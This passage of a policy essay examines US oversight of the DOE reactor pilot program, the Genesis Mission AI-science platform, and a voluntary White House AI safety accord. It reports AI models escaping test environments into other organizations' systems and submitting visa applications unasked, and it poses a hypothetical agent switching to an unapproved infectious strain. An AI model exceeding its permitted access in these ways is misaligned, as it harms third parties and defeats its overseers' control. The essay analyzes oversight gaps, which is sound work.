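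Lyman replied that the designs had existed mainly on paper, so nobody had much experience of how they would behave. He told Michigan Public (2026) that any reactor, "no matter how safe it looks on paper," could have a severe accident. In his view, that called for more review before construction. Jordan Bramble, who runs Antares, instead argued that because of this lack of experience, developers have to build prototypes before commercial reactors.

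Bramble is surely right that somebody has to build the first reactor of a new design. A small, remote prototype is a sensible way to learn about the design, and it may justify accepting more uncertainty than a commercial plant would. But that argument doesn't depend on the July 4 deadline or on having the same department promote and regulate the reactors.

### Four reactors by the deadline

*Reactor Pilot Program Update*, a presentation by Garrish, the department's assistant secretary for nuclear energy, gives the dates and power levels of the first four reactors.

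| Reactor and company | Final safety analysis approved | Critical | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0, Antares Nuclear | April 2026 | June 4 | Under 100 watts |
| Ward 250, Valar Atomics | April 23 | June 18 | Near zero at first, 100,000 watts of heat on July 2 |
| Unity, Deployable Energy | June 11 | June 30 | Under 1 watt |
| Aalo Atomics' test assembly | April 30 | July 4 | Under 10 watts |

The Department of Energy (2026) announced that it had "surpassed" Trump's request. This is true, but the margin was smaller than it looks because the count includes Deployable Energy, which was not one of the 10 companies chosen in 2025. It joined in April 2026 through the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad, which the department had created to continue and extend the pilot program. Three of the original 11 projects met the goal, the last of them on the July 4 deadline.

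Deployable also had the quickest review. The department approved its preliminary safety analysis on May 22 and the final version 20 days later, and the reactor went critical 19 days after that. There was less to review because the test used ordinary low-enriched fuel at less than one watt, in an existing reactor building at Idaho National Laboratory, so the speed does not by itself show schedule pressure.

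In NPR's *Red, white and glowing blue* (2026), Touran was delighted by the program's pace, saying, "We haven't done anything this fast, basically ever," while Lyman called the race "essentially an exercise in public relations."

### What a zero-power test shows

Physicists describe a chain reaction with a number called *k*, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. At exactly 1, the reactor is critical and its power holds steady. This can happen at almost any power level, from one watt to the 3 billion watts of heat that a large commercial reactor produces.

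A "zero-power" test runs the reactor at the bottom of this range. It can show that the builders have enough fuel in the right arrangement, that the control system can start and stop the reaction, and that their computer models predict *k* accurately. These are real achievements for a new company, and no reactor can produce electricity without them.

The test shows very little about heat, which causes most of the engineering difficulty. In a hot core, parts expand and materials absorb neutrons differently, so *k* changes. Coolant has to reach every part of the core, and pipes and welds have to survive the temperature for years. Mark-0 had no equipment for removing heat or generating electricity, according to *The deadline arrives* (2026) and related coverage in Nuclear News. Both Mark-0 and Aalo's assembly ran without coolant.

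Heat also remains a problem after the chain reaction stops, because fission leaves behind radioactive fragments that continue to decay. Just after shutdown, they give off roughly 6% of the reactor's earlier power. This leftover heat melted the core at Three Mile Island. Aalo plans a full-power test in 2027 of a reactor that produces 30 million watts of heat, three million times the limit for its July test. If that reactor shut down after a long run, it would still have to get rid of nearly 2 million watts, compared with less than one watt for the July assembly.

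(The department's announcement gave the July assembly the name Aalo-X, but that is the name of the full-power reactor, which Aalo is building on the same site.)

Low power doesn't guarantee safety either. In 1961 an operator pulled a control rod too far out of a small, idle Army reactor in Idaho, and the surge of power killed all three men on duty.

Valar's reactor went further than the other three. It was complete when it went critical, with its cooling, controls and power equipment in place, according to POWER Magazine's *Valar Atomic's Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical*. It was also the first reactor the department had authorized outside its laboratories, and it operated in a tentlike structure in the Utah desert. Two weeks later it reached 100 kilowatts of heat and generated enough electricity to run a small Nvidia computer. Valar said that "criticality proves the physics;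 power operations prove the engineering." Lyman's complaint about public relations therefore seems fair as a judgment of how close the other three reactors were to producing power, but too harsh for Valar's.

Trump's order did not say how much power the reactors had to produce. This probably made the deadline much less dangerous, because a company running late could test a cold core and postpone the cooling system to a later year. NASA had no comparably easy way to meet Kennedy's deadline for a Moon landing. The drawback is that three of the four tests provided little evidence on the safety questions that matter most for a power plant.

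### After July 4

Some companies missed the July 4 date. Radiant Industries was assembling its reactor in Idaho in June but did not expect to reach criticality in time. In December the department authorized it to start up, according to World Nuclear News' *Kaleidos microreactor to start up at test bed 'in days'* (2026). Radiant evidently kept its place in the program despite being five months late. The department needed any three reactors to succeed, much as DARPA needed no particular team to win its driverless races. This must have eased the pressure on each review, though it would have helped less by late June, when few candidates remained.

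The harder tests are still to come. Antares plans to generate electricity in 2027 with a reactor that produces a megawatt of heat. Deployable wants to finish full-power tests by July 4, 2027, and demonstrate a reactor for ships by July 4, 2028. *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors* (Acharya and Tamborrino, 2026) cites experts who said it could be years before enough small reactors exist to supply a meaningful amount of electricity.

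It will also take years to learn much from the reactors' accident record. Even if the first four had run continuously from their start dates until early December 2026, they would have accumulated less than two reactor-years. The Navy's reactors had accumulated more than 5,400 by 2003.

The department has meanwhile extended its approach to other work. In August 2026 it announced "Project Velocity," which revised 46 directives for its national laboratories, nuclear production plants and other sites, and canceled four more. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray asked the department's acting inspector general to investigate whether contractors had drafted any of the changes and what risk analysis supported them. They also worried about losing standard injury reports and formal procedures for settling disputes.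 Their request is not evidence that anything went wrong. Although these directives are separate from the pilot program's orders, the same questions would apply to the pilot program.

Some reactor companies want to avoid the NRC for commercial reactors as well. The developer Last Energy, along with Texas and Utah, sued the NRC, arguing that it has no authority to license certain small reactors, and Valar joined the suit. A victory could shift some of that authority to the states (Camacho, 2025, *NRC lawsuit could hand states power over advanced reactors*), which many people in the industry feared would do more harm than good. Taylor said that Valar still intended to apply for an NRC license "when we're ready."

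### From test reactor to commercial license

A company that wants to sell power from one of these designs normally needs an NRC license, so the pilot program may only have postponed independent review. How thorough that review will be depends partly on a rule that the NRC finalized on October 22, 2026 (Patel, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*).

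The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already required companies with new types of reactors to demonstrate that the safety features would work, using evidence such as analyses, tests or a prototype. The new rule lets them cite an earlier authorization by the Energy Department or the military as part of that demonstration. The agency's *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy* requires the company to show how the earlier authorization satisfies NRC regulations and to account for any differences in the design, its hazards, its location or the assumptions behind the safety analysis.

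Aalo, for example, could cite its July test as evidence that it understands the physics of its core. But the test used no coolant, so Aalo could not reasonably cite it to show that liquid sodium would keep a commercial reactor from overheating. For that it would need other evidence, perhaps from the full-power test planned for 2027. On paper, then, the rule stops a company from using a very limited test as general proof that its reactor is safe.

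The instructions behind the rule are less cautious. In another order signed the same day in May 2025, Trump told the NRC to focus solely on risks from the new commercial use and not to revisit those the department had already addressed. The NRC said in 2025 that it would "build on that work, not repeat it," if the department's safety analysis was sound. This would save much duplicated work if the department had reviewed a design well, but the NRC would be less likely to find anything the department's reviewers had missed while hurrying to meet the deadline.

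Macfarlane considered this a bigger danger than the test reactors, because companies hope to build dozens or hundreds of copies. Radiant, for example, is building a factory to make about 50 reactors a year. Macfarlane thought the NRC could use the department's findings as one piece of evidence but had to do "their own separate analysis." The rule allows this, but the NRC's staff would have to be willing to reopen questions that the president has told them to treat as settled.

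## The Genesis Mission

On November 24, 2025, six months after ordering the Energy Department to approve test reactors, President Trump gave it a second program, the Genesis Mission, which applies artificial intelligence to scientific research. Its leaders aim to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. Trump's order sets detailed security requirements but does not mention safety. Federal laboratories' existing safety rules cover the work, but they are generally based on the assumption that a person decides which experiment to do next.

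### A platform and its deadlines

Trump's order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. Trump directed Energy Secretary Chris Wright to set up the American Science and Security Platform, which would combine the department's supercomputers, federal scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a "closed-loop AI experimentation platform." In a closed loop, an AI system proposes an experiment, robots carry it out, and the AI system uses the results to choose the next one. People set the goal but may not review every step. AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of tasks on their own, would do much of the work.

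Wright had 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific challenges, 120 days to choose the first data and models, and 240 days to review the government's robotic laboratories. Within 270 days, by August 21, 2026, he was to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge, if money was available.

This deadline was much less demanding than the one for the reactors, three of which Wright had to approve. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) pointed out in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* that an executive order cannot create funding or legal authority, and that most of the early tasks were planning and coordination. But Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and one of the program's leaders, urged speed, telling a House committee in December 2025 that "we just have to act like our life depends on it," according to FedScoop's *Energy official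 emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals*.

### Who is in charge

Under the order, Wright operates the platform, makes sure it meets security requirements and decides how to vet its users. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser and director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, provides "general leadership," which includes coordinating other agencies and settling the list of challenges.

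The participants describe this arrangement differently. The Department of Energy wrote in *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) that it leads the mission "in coordination with" the science adviser, while NASA says Kratsios's office leads it. This may only be a disagreement about credit, but Rickover's warning that "no one is responsible" when responsibility is shared applies here. For example, four agencies are supposed to build autonomous laboratories together, and a single experiment might use one agency's money, another's robots and the Energy Department's platform.

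Gil, whom the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) names as the mission's director, manages the program day to day. According to a presentation from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), the laboratory's Brian Spears is the technical director and Rick Stevens of Argonne is the deputy.

Gil's other job matters for safety because it puts the person answerable for the mission's progress in charge of many of the laboratories that would host its experiments. Ten of the department's 17 national laboratories belong solely to its Office of Science, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), and that office is part of Gil's organization.

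### Security requirements without safety requirements

The order requires the platform to meet federal standards for classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity. Outside partners must also comply with privacy and export rules, and Wright must ensure "the highest standards of vetting" for anyone who wants access.

The words "safe" and "safety" do not appear in the order. "Risk" appears twice, in phrases about cybersecurity. Wright must report to the president every year on six subjects: the platform's status, its users, cooperation among laboratories, research results, partnerships with companies, and any new authority or help the mission needs. None of the six covers accidents or near misses, though Wright could raise a safety problem under the last one.

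A word search is a crude test, because presidents often leave safety to existing law, and Trump's order applies only "consistent with applicable law." Wright's review of robotic laboratories was also supposed to cover the "technical and operational standards needed," which could easily include safety standards. But when Reagan preserved Naval Reactors by executive order, he explicitly made its director responsible for reactor safety, and Trump gave nobody a similar duty for AI-directed experiments.

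Security measures can prevent some accidents. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* distinguishes biosecurity, which mainly covers theft and deliberate misuse, from biosafety, which covers accidents. It notes that tracking dangerous materials and restricting who can handle them helps with both. The mission's vetting should therefore keep out some careless people as well as hostile ones. Vetting is less useful when a trustworthy scientist hands the work to an AI agent, because a background check on the scientist does not assess how the agent will behave.

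### The rules that already apply

The best defense of the order is that laboratories had safety rules long before the mission, and the order repealed none of them. For example, a chemist who uses an AI agent still needs a fume hood. Repeating every existing rule would have made the order longer without protecting anyone.

| Existing rules | What they cover | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department worker safety regulation | Hazards to people working at its laboratories | The department's own enforcement staff |
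| Select agent regulations | Several dozen especially dangerous pathogens and toxins | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Agriculture Department |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines | Genetic engineering at institutions that receive NIH money for it | Each institution's biosafety committee, backed by NIH's power to withhold funds |
| Export controls | Sending sensitive goods or knowledge abroad, or sharing some of it with foreigners in the United States | The Commerce and State departments, and the Energy Department for some nuclear technology |

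The select agent regulations provide the most independent check. A laboratory must register before it can work with a listed pathogen, and regulators who don't answer to Wright or Gil can inspect it and suspend its registration. But most biology experiments involve nothing on the list, and for those the checks are mainly internal to the laboratory or the department.

The department has also been changing the existing rules, revising both its laboratory directives and its reactor orders. Some of those changes may be sensible, but a defense that relies on existing rules depends on how good the remaining rules are.

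Federal rules also have less influence outside federal projects. Sokhansanj and Arnold noted that if a private scientist used the government's models or data to plan work in a private laboratory, that work might be entirely outside federal oversight. DARPA's precautions for driverless cars had a similar limit.

### Unfinished rules for risky biology

The existing rules were least settled for the most dangerous biological research. In May 2025 Trump signed an order on "gain-of-function" research, which can make a pathogen more harmful or help it spread. The order gave the government 120 days to replace its 2024 policy on research with dangerous pathogens. It also called for revised rules for screening synthetic DNA orders, and for a plan to govern risky research that the government doesn't fund.

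Sokhansanj and Arnold wrote that by December 2025, NIH and the Agriculture Department had banned funding for gain-of-function research, but several of the other changes were unfinished. The replacement policy had been due in September. The Genesis Mission made its first awards that December and entered 2026 with its own deadlines, while the government was still working on rules for some of the research it might speed up.

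A ban is a poor way to supervise work that starts out harmless and gradually changes, though it is easy to understand and may be the right response to the most dangerous experiments. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology* calls the moratorium "essentially a stop-work order on innovation" and lists it among a few blunt tools. The commission also complained that the government imposes safety requirements without helping researchers develop ways to meet them.

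Trump chose Kratsios's office, which also helps lead the Genesis Mission, to write the new biology rules. Mueller had a similar dual role during Apollo. The two roles conflict less here because the biology rules cover far more than the mission, and a strict rule would affect few of the mission's projects. But if a rule threatened to delay an important project, Kratsios would have reasons both to keep the rule and to loosen it.

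### A hypothetical biology experiment

In this invented case, a university team wants an enzyme that keeps working at high temperatures. The team uses the platform to give the job to an AI agent, which directs robots at an Office of Science laboratory. Every night the robots put 200 versions of a gene into a harmless strain of bacteria, grow the bacteria and measure the enzyme. Every morning the agent uses the results to choose the next 200 versions.

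The laboratory's biosafety committee has approved the work with that strain. On the ninth night, the agent calculates that a different strain in the laboratory's freezer would produce the enzyme better. The agent instructs the robots to use the new strain, which can infect people but is not on the select agent list.

Several people have written limits that ought to prevent this. The laboratory's committee, which the department's worker safety regulation requires, decides which organisms the team may use and how the laboratory must contain them. But these limits apply to the laboratory and its staff, and they restrain the robots only if someone has built them into the software. An engineer at the laboratory or a member of Spears's platform team could do this, and the company that supplied the AI model may also block some biology requests. Trump's order does not assign any of them the task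 of building in the limits.

The committee could approve the new strain if the team asked, perhaps with stricter containment. But when the mission began, only the under secretary responsible for a laboratory could grant relief from the worker safety regulation itself, after a recommendation from the department's safety office. For this laboratory, that under secretary would be Gil, the mission's director.

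This is the same as the program manager's waiver power, but the temptation to misuse it seems small because the mission has nearly 300 projects and does not depend on any one of them. Gil would have more reason to worry about an accident that discredited the whole mission than about a delay in developing one enzyme. The pressure to misuse the power would be greater if the experiment were a showpiece for the president.

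Many people could stop the run. Laboratory workers have the right to halt work when they discover a serious hazard. The committee can suspend its approval, and the laboratory's director can shut down the robots. Whoever manages access to the platform could presumably cut off the agent, as could the company that runs the model. But cutting off the agent might leave the robots with open dishes of live bacteria, so somebody also has to write a safe shutdown procedure.

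The harder problem is that none of these people might know about the change in time. If the committee meets once a month, the agent can test 6,000 versions between meetings. Before the Apollo 1 fire, a revised procedure never reached the safety office at Kennedy Space Center, and an agent can revise its procedure every night.

Distance makes this worse, because the scientist who understands an experiment could be a thousand miles from the technician who has the right to stop it. The government wants autonomous laboratories that scientists can "run and replicate from anywhere in the country," according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

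| Power | Who probably holds it | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Writing limits | The biosafety committee and the Energy Department | Who limits the agent's instructions to the robots |
| Waiving them | The committee for its own approval, Gil for the worker safety regulation | Whether a change by the agent counts as a new experiment |
| Verifying compliance | The laboratory's safety staff and the department's inspectors | Who checks the agent's software |
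| Stopping the run | Laboratory workers and managers, the committee | Who would notice the change overnight |
| Budgets and careers | The laboratory's contractor for its safety staff, Gil for the research awards | Little |

A laboratory could adapt the approach of the X-62A fighter's safety trip system, which could stay the same when the AI changed. It could put a simple controller between the agent and the robots to reject any organism the committee had not approved. The agent could then try any experiment within those limits. Some laboratories may already do this, but the mission would be safer if someone were responsible for requiring it.

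The controller would not catch everything, because adding the wrong gene can make an approved strain hazardous and a list of organisms would not reveal that. The laboratory would still need a biologist to review the agent's plans, at least when they differed greatly from the approved work.

### The first year

The Department of Energy announced more than $320 million in awards on December 10, 2025, to begin building the platform (*Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*, 2025). Before Trump signed the order, Congress had already given the department $150 million for AI models, including "self-improving" ones. In March 2026 the department offered researchers another $293 million and received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks.

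By October it had assembled 297 projects at 369 institutions. The biology projects include one to design enzymes and another to expand a database of RNA structures, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). Both seem to involve mainly data and computer models, so they pose little danger of the kind in the hypothetical case. The risk will grow as more projects connect their models to robots.

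The department showed the platform to an audience in Washington on July 22, 2026, a month before the 270-day deadline. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reported that the demonstration came after several delays and was a recorded video, which disappointed some attendees. A researcher would sign in once, choose an AI model and receive a key, with "no waiting on procurement," the narrator promised. Users could also build their own tools and connect them to the platform.

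The system is meant to be easy to access, and most of its users will be doing harmless work. But verification is harder when new tools can be added, because a reviewer who approves an agent today may not know what it will be able to control next month. A tool that runs a simulation needs much less scrutiny than one that operates a robot.

The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Announces Aires Tide, a National Security Innovation* (2026) had already claimed the platform's "first tangible demonstration" in June. Aires Tide is an experimental flight vehicle that engineers designed with AI and 3D printing. Trump's order did not define an initial operating capability, so the department could reasonably cite either event as one. As with the reactors, a loosely worded goal let officials meet the deadline without taking much risk.

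In July the White House announced more than $5 billion in commitments to the Genesis Mission from over 15 agencies. The Department of Energy (2026) said the same day that partners had promised more than $800 million in computing, AI models, expertise and cash. By November the department valued their contribution of AI tools and computing resources at $2.5 billion. The first companies on its list of collaborators included Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to insideHPC's *DOE Launches HPC-AI-Quantum ‘Genesis Mission’ Research Platform* (2025).

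These contributions save public money, but they could put the department in an awkward position if its staff found that a partner's model behaved dangerously in a laboratory. The staff would have to restrict a product that the mission depended on and that the partner had supplied on favorable terms. NASA's safety staff had a stronger version of this problem because they depended on program money. Having several suppliers helps, because the department could drop one model and use another.

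Gil has presented the mission as an "internet of science" that would connect laboratories, universities and companies. In February 2026 he predicted that research could become a hundred times faster, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). In November he returned to that idea and disputed reports that his office was diverting other research money to the mission, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026).

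The proposed budget for 2027 helps explain the worry. The administration asked for $1.2 billion for a new office of AI and quantum computing and $396 million for the department's biological and environmental research, down from $854 million. The House spending bill included no money for the new office and $800 million for biological and environmental research. A deep cut to that research could affect safety as well as science, since the department would need experienced biologists to judge what an AI agent proposes to do with a microbe.

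### Using AI to check the work

Some of the mission's projects would apply AI to safety checks. According to the White House, the weapons program aims to use AI agents to "compress the design, testing, and certification" of conventional and nuclear weapon components. Idaho National Laboratory leads Prometheus, a project with 32 partners that would use AI in designing, licensing, building and operating nuclear plants. The Institute for Progress' *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* notes that the mission's challenges also include speeding up the department's own permitting.

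This could make the work safer, because an engineer who can simulate a thousand possible failures instead of ten is more likely to find the one that matters. Software could also compare old requirements with the hardware, which is tedious to do by hand. Such a check might have caught the mistake in Apollo 13's oxygen tank.

But a check loses much of its value if it repeats the designer's mistakes. If engineers use one model both to design a valve and to predict how it will fail, an error in how the model represents the metal could affect both answers. A separate model would help, though two models trained on similar data may make the same errors. Physical tests are slower, but they don't depend on the model being right.

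The department's inspector general reported in December 2025 that the agency had no department-wide framework for governing AI and cybersecurity and needed clearer lines of authority, according to MeriTalk. The finding was about the department in general, and the mission was then only a month old.

Congress could assign safety duties by law. A bill introduced in the House that same month would give Trump's order "the force and effect of law," according to AIP's *GENESIS Act of 2025* (2025). That would make the mission harder for a later president to cancel, as a 1984 law did for Naval Reactors. But unless lawmakers also made someone responsible for safety, the bill would write into law an arrangement in which nobody has that duty.

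### Data centers on federal land

In July 2025 the Energy Department also chose four of its sites for private AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. President Biden had set security conditions for such projects in an order that January, but President Trump revoked it in July.

Ordinary construction, electrical and fire rules protect the people at these sites but do not address what a company's AI models might do once they are running. As the landlord, the department could address those risks through lease conditions, such as outside testing of the most capable models, and end the lease of a company that broke them. A missile range has similar leverage over its customers. But a company that disliked the terms could build on private land instead, so strict leases would work best if the same requirements applied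 everywhere. For now, the federal government relies largely on voluntary commitments from the companies.

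## The White House accord with AI companies

Private companies build the most capable AI systems, mostly with their own money, and they don't need a federal license to train or release one. The US government therefore has less control over these systems than it had over Apollo's spacecraft or the Navy's reactors. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for all AI. The new term did not change which technologies federal law covers, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

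California already had a binding law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), which requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. But the companies write the plans, so the state mostly holds them to their own promises. The White House accord goes further by calling for outside audits, but it is not enforceable.

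### What the companies promised

The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is part of SpaceX. Trump posted the accord on social media. One of its two pages was for signatures, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon, which also build large models, did not sign.

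Under the accord, each company should monitor what its most advanced models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. The monitoring covers risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. An internal team should check that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator should make a separate assessment. A committee of independent directors should receive reports from everyone involved and ensure that the company acts on them.

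Companies should also make sure their models don't hack into computer systems or enter them in unintended ways. Mascellino noted that Anthropic had already reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. For now, a company that broke its commitments would risk bad publicity, angry officials and, if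 it had misled customers, perhaps a Federal Trade Commission case for deceptive business practices.

### The first deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. On December 3, 2026, the companies met with the administration's AI task force and agreed on several. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company should do |
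|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

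The companies gave themselves four weeks to hire an auditor but set no date for the auditor to finish, as Stan pointed out. They promised only to "aim" for the board meeting. The accord has no penalties for missing a deadline, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026).

The auditors are also due a month before the standards. That could be useful if they comment on the draft standards, but an auditor who signs a contract in December may not know what it will have to check.

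### Who writes the standards and pays the auditors

The companies write their own standards. The White House statement called them "minimum internal standards," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), and the published commitments don't require anyone in government to approve them. This gives companies an incentive to set easy standards, because demanding ones make them more likely to fail their audits. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards and best practices. A company with very weak standards might have to defend them to its competitors, though the companies could also agree on standards that suit them all.

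Each company also chooses and hires its own auditor, and so presumably pays for the audit. NASA's safety offices had a similar problem when they depended on money from the programs they checked. An auditor with many clients depends less on any one of them, but there are only six signatories, and only a few organizations know how to evaluate the most advanced models.

Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment there. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other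 people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much difference the source of the money made. It is also much easier to remeasure smoke from a chimney than to repeat a judgment about whether an AI model is safe. That probably makes the problem worse for AI, since an auditor who skews a judgment is harder to catch.

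US law is stricter about financial auditors. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. At publicly traded companies, independent directors must hire and oversee the auditor. The auditor can't sell the company most kinds of consulting, and a public board inspects audit firms. Auditors apply accounting rules that the company didn't write, and shareholders can read their opinion.

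The accord adopts little from the rules on company accounts beyond the committee of independent directors. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the AI task force, should recognize what is missing because he ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces those rules, from 2017 to 2020.

### After a bad audit

In this invented case, a company's standard requires its monitoring software to catch 95% of a model's attempts to enter systems it has no permission to use. Three weeks before the model's planned release, the auditor stages 200 attempts. The software catches 170 of them, or 85%, which is too far below the standard to be explained by chance.

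The auditor reports this to the board committee. The committee could insist on delaying the release until engineers fix the software, or it could accept a promise to fix it afterward. Management could argue that 95% was unrealistic and lower the standard to 80%. The accord makes the committee responsible for getting the problem fixed, but it doesn't block the release in the meantime. The public might never hear about this, because the companies have not promised to publish the audits.

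The company therefore writes the requirement, can waive it, and decides whether to stop. The outside auditor has only part of the power to verify, and the company can hire a different auditor the following year.

Supporters of the accord can reply that a weak audit in 2027 is better than a strong one in 2030. Experts still disagree about how to test whether a model is safe, and a law passed now might lock in bad tests. The companies' engineers also know these systems better than any federal office does. These are good reasons to begin with voluntary audits, and lawmakers could use the results to write better rules. But they could do so only if the companies shared the results with them, and keeping the results secret doesn't make an audit faster.

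### The task force and the standards center

Trump announced the task force, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4, 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). It adopted its charter on October 15. That began a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI, Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The period ends in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the accord's last deadline.

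Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run the working group on the accord. Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense and one of the task force's three vice chairs, is responsible for building a system for companies to warn the government about hacks, breaches and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards), according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

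The task force had already begun to address AI companies as a regulator would. A State Department spokesman had said that an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, and the task force responded by telling AI companies to report "rogue behavior" and fix it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described this as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The task force's leaders warned that late notification and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated."

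But the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, and Congress has not given it the power to fine anyone. A company that reported an incident late would be defying powerful officials without necessarily breaking a law. Most companies would probably comply because they want government contracts and goodwill. That pressure works best on companies that need something from the administration, and the officials applying it may want something in return. Michael Kratsios, for example, attended the December meeting with the companies and also helps lead the Genesis Mission, which uses AI tools from several of them.

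The task force has also asked the president's outside science advisers to report on risks to cybersecurity and infrastructure, risks from biology and other technology with military uses, and risks from models that people can't control or hold anyone accountable for. The advisers can recommend safety requirements but can't impose them.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most relevant technical job of any federal office. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose AI standards are voluntary. The center tests models under agreements with the companies that make them. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the center had found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a program that can use websites on a person's behalf. An attacker could have exploited these flaws to take over the agent's session, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI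 said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

Nobody needed the power to stop OpenAI in that case, because the fix was quick and the company had good reason to want it. The arrangement would be much weaker if the center found a problem that took six months to fix, because the company could release the model without waiting for the fix.

The administration has made little use of the center. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The order explicitly ruled out any licensing or approval requirement, Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* noted. It also gave the center no role, and the Commerce Department declined to explain why, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported.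 According to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026), the order concentrated on cybersecurity and national security. That may be why other agencies received the work.

The government has some binding powers outside the accord. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) reports that concerns about the cybersecurity risks of Anthropic's newest models led to federal export controls soon after the June order. Such controls can keep a model away from foreign users, which is a limited kind of stop authority. They are a poor substitute for safety requirements because a model can do a lot of damage without being exported.

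| Body | Can it require? | Can it test? | Can it advise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI task force | It makes demands, with no penalties of its own | No testing role announced | Yes |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No | Yes, if the company agrees | Yes |
| President's science advisers | No | No | Yes |
| Export control officials | Yes, for foreign access | Not their main job | Yes |
| Congress | Yes, by passing a law | No | Yes |

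### Authority inside the companies

Because outsiders have so few powers, a lot depends on who inside the companies can object or stop work. On October 9, ten days after the accord, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

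The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

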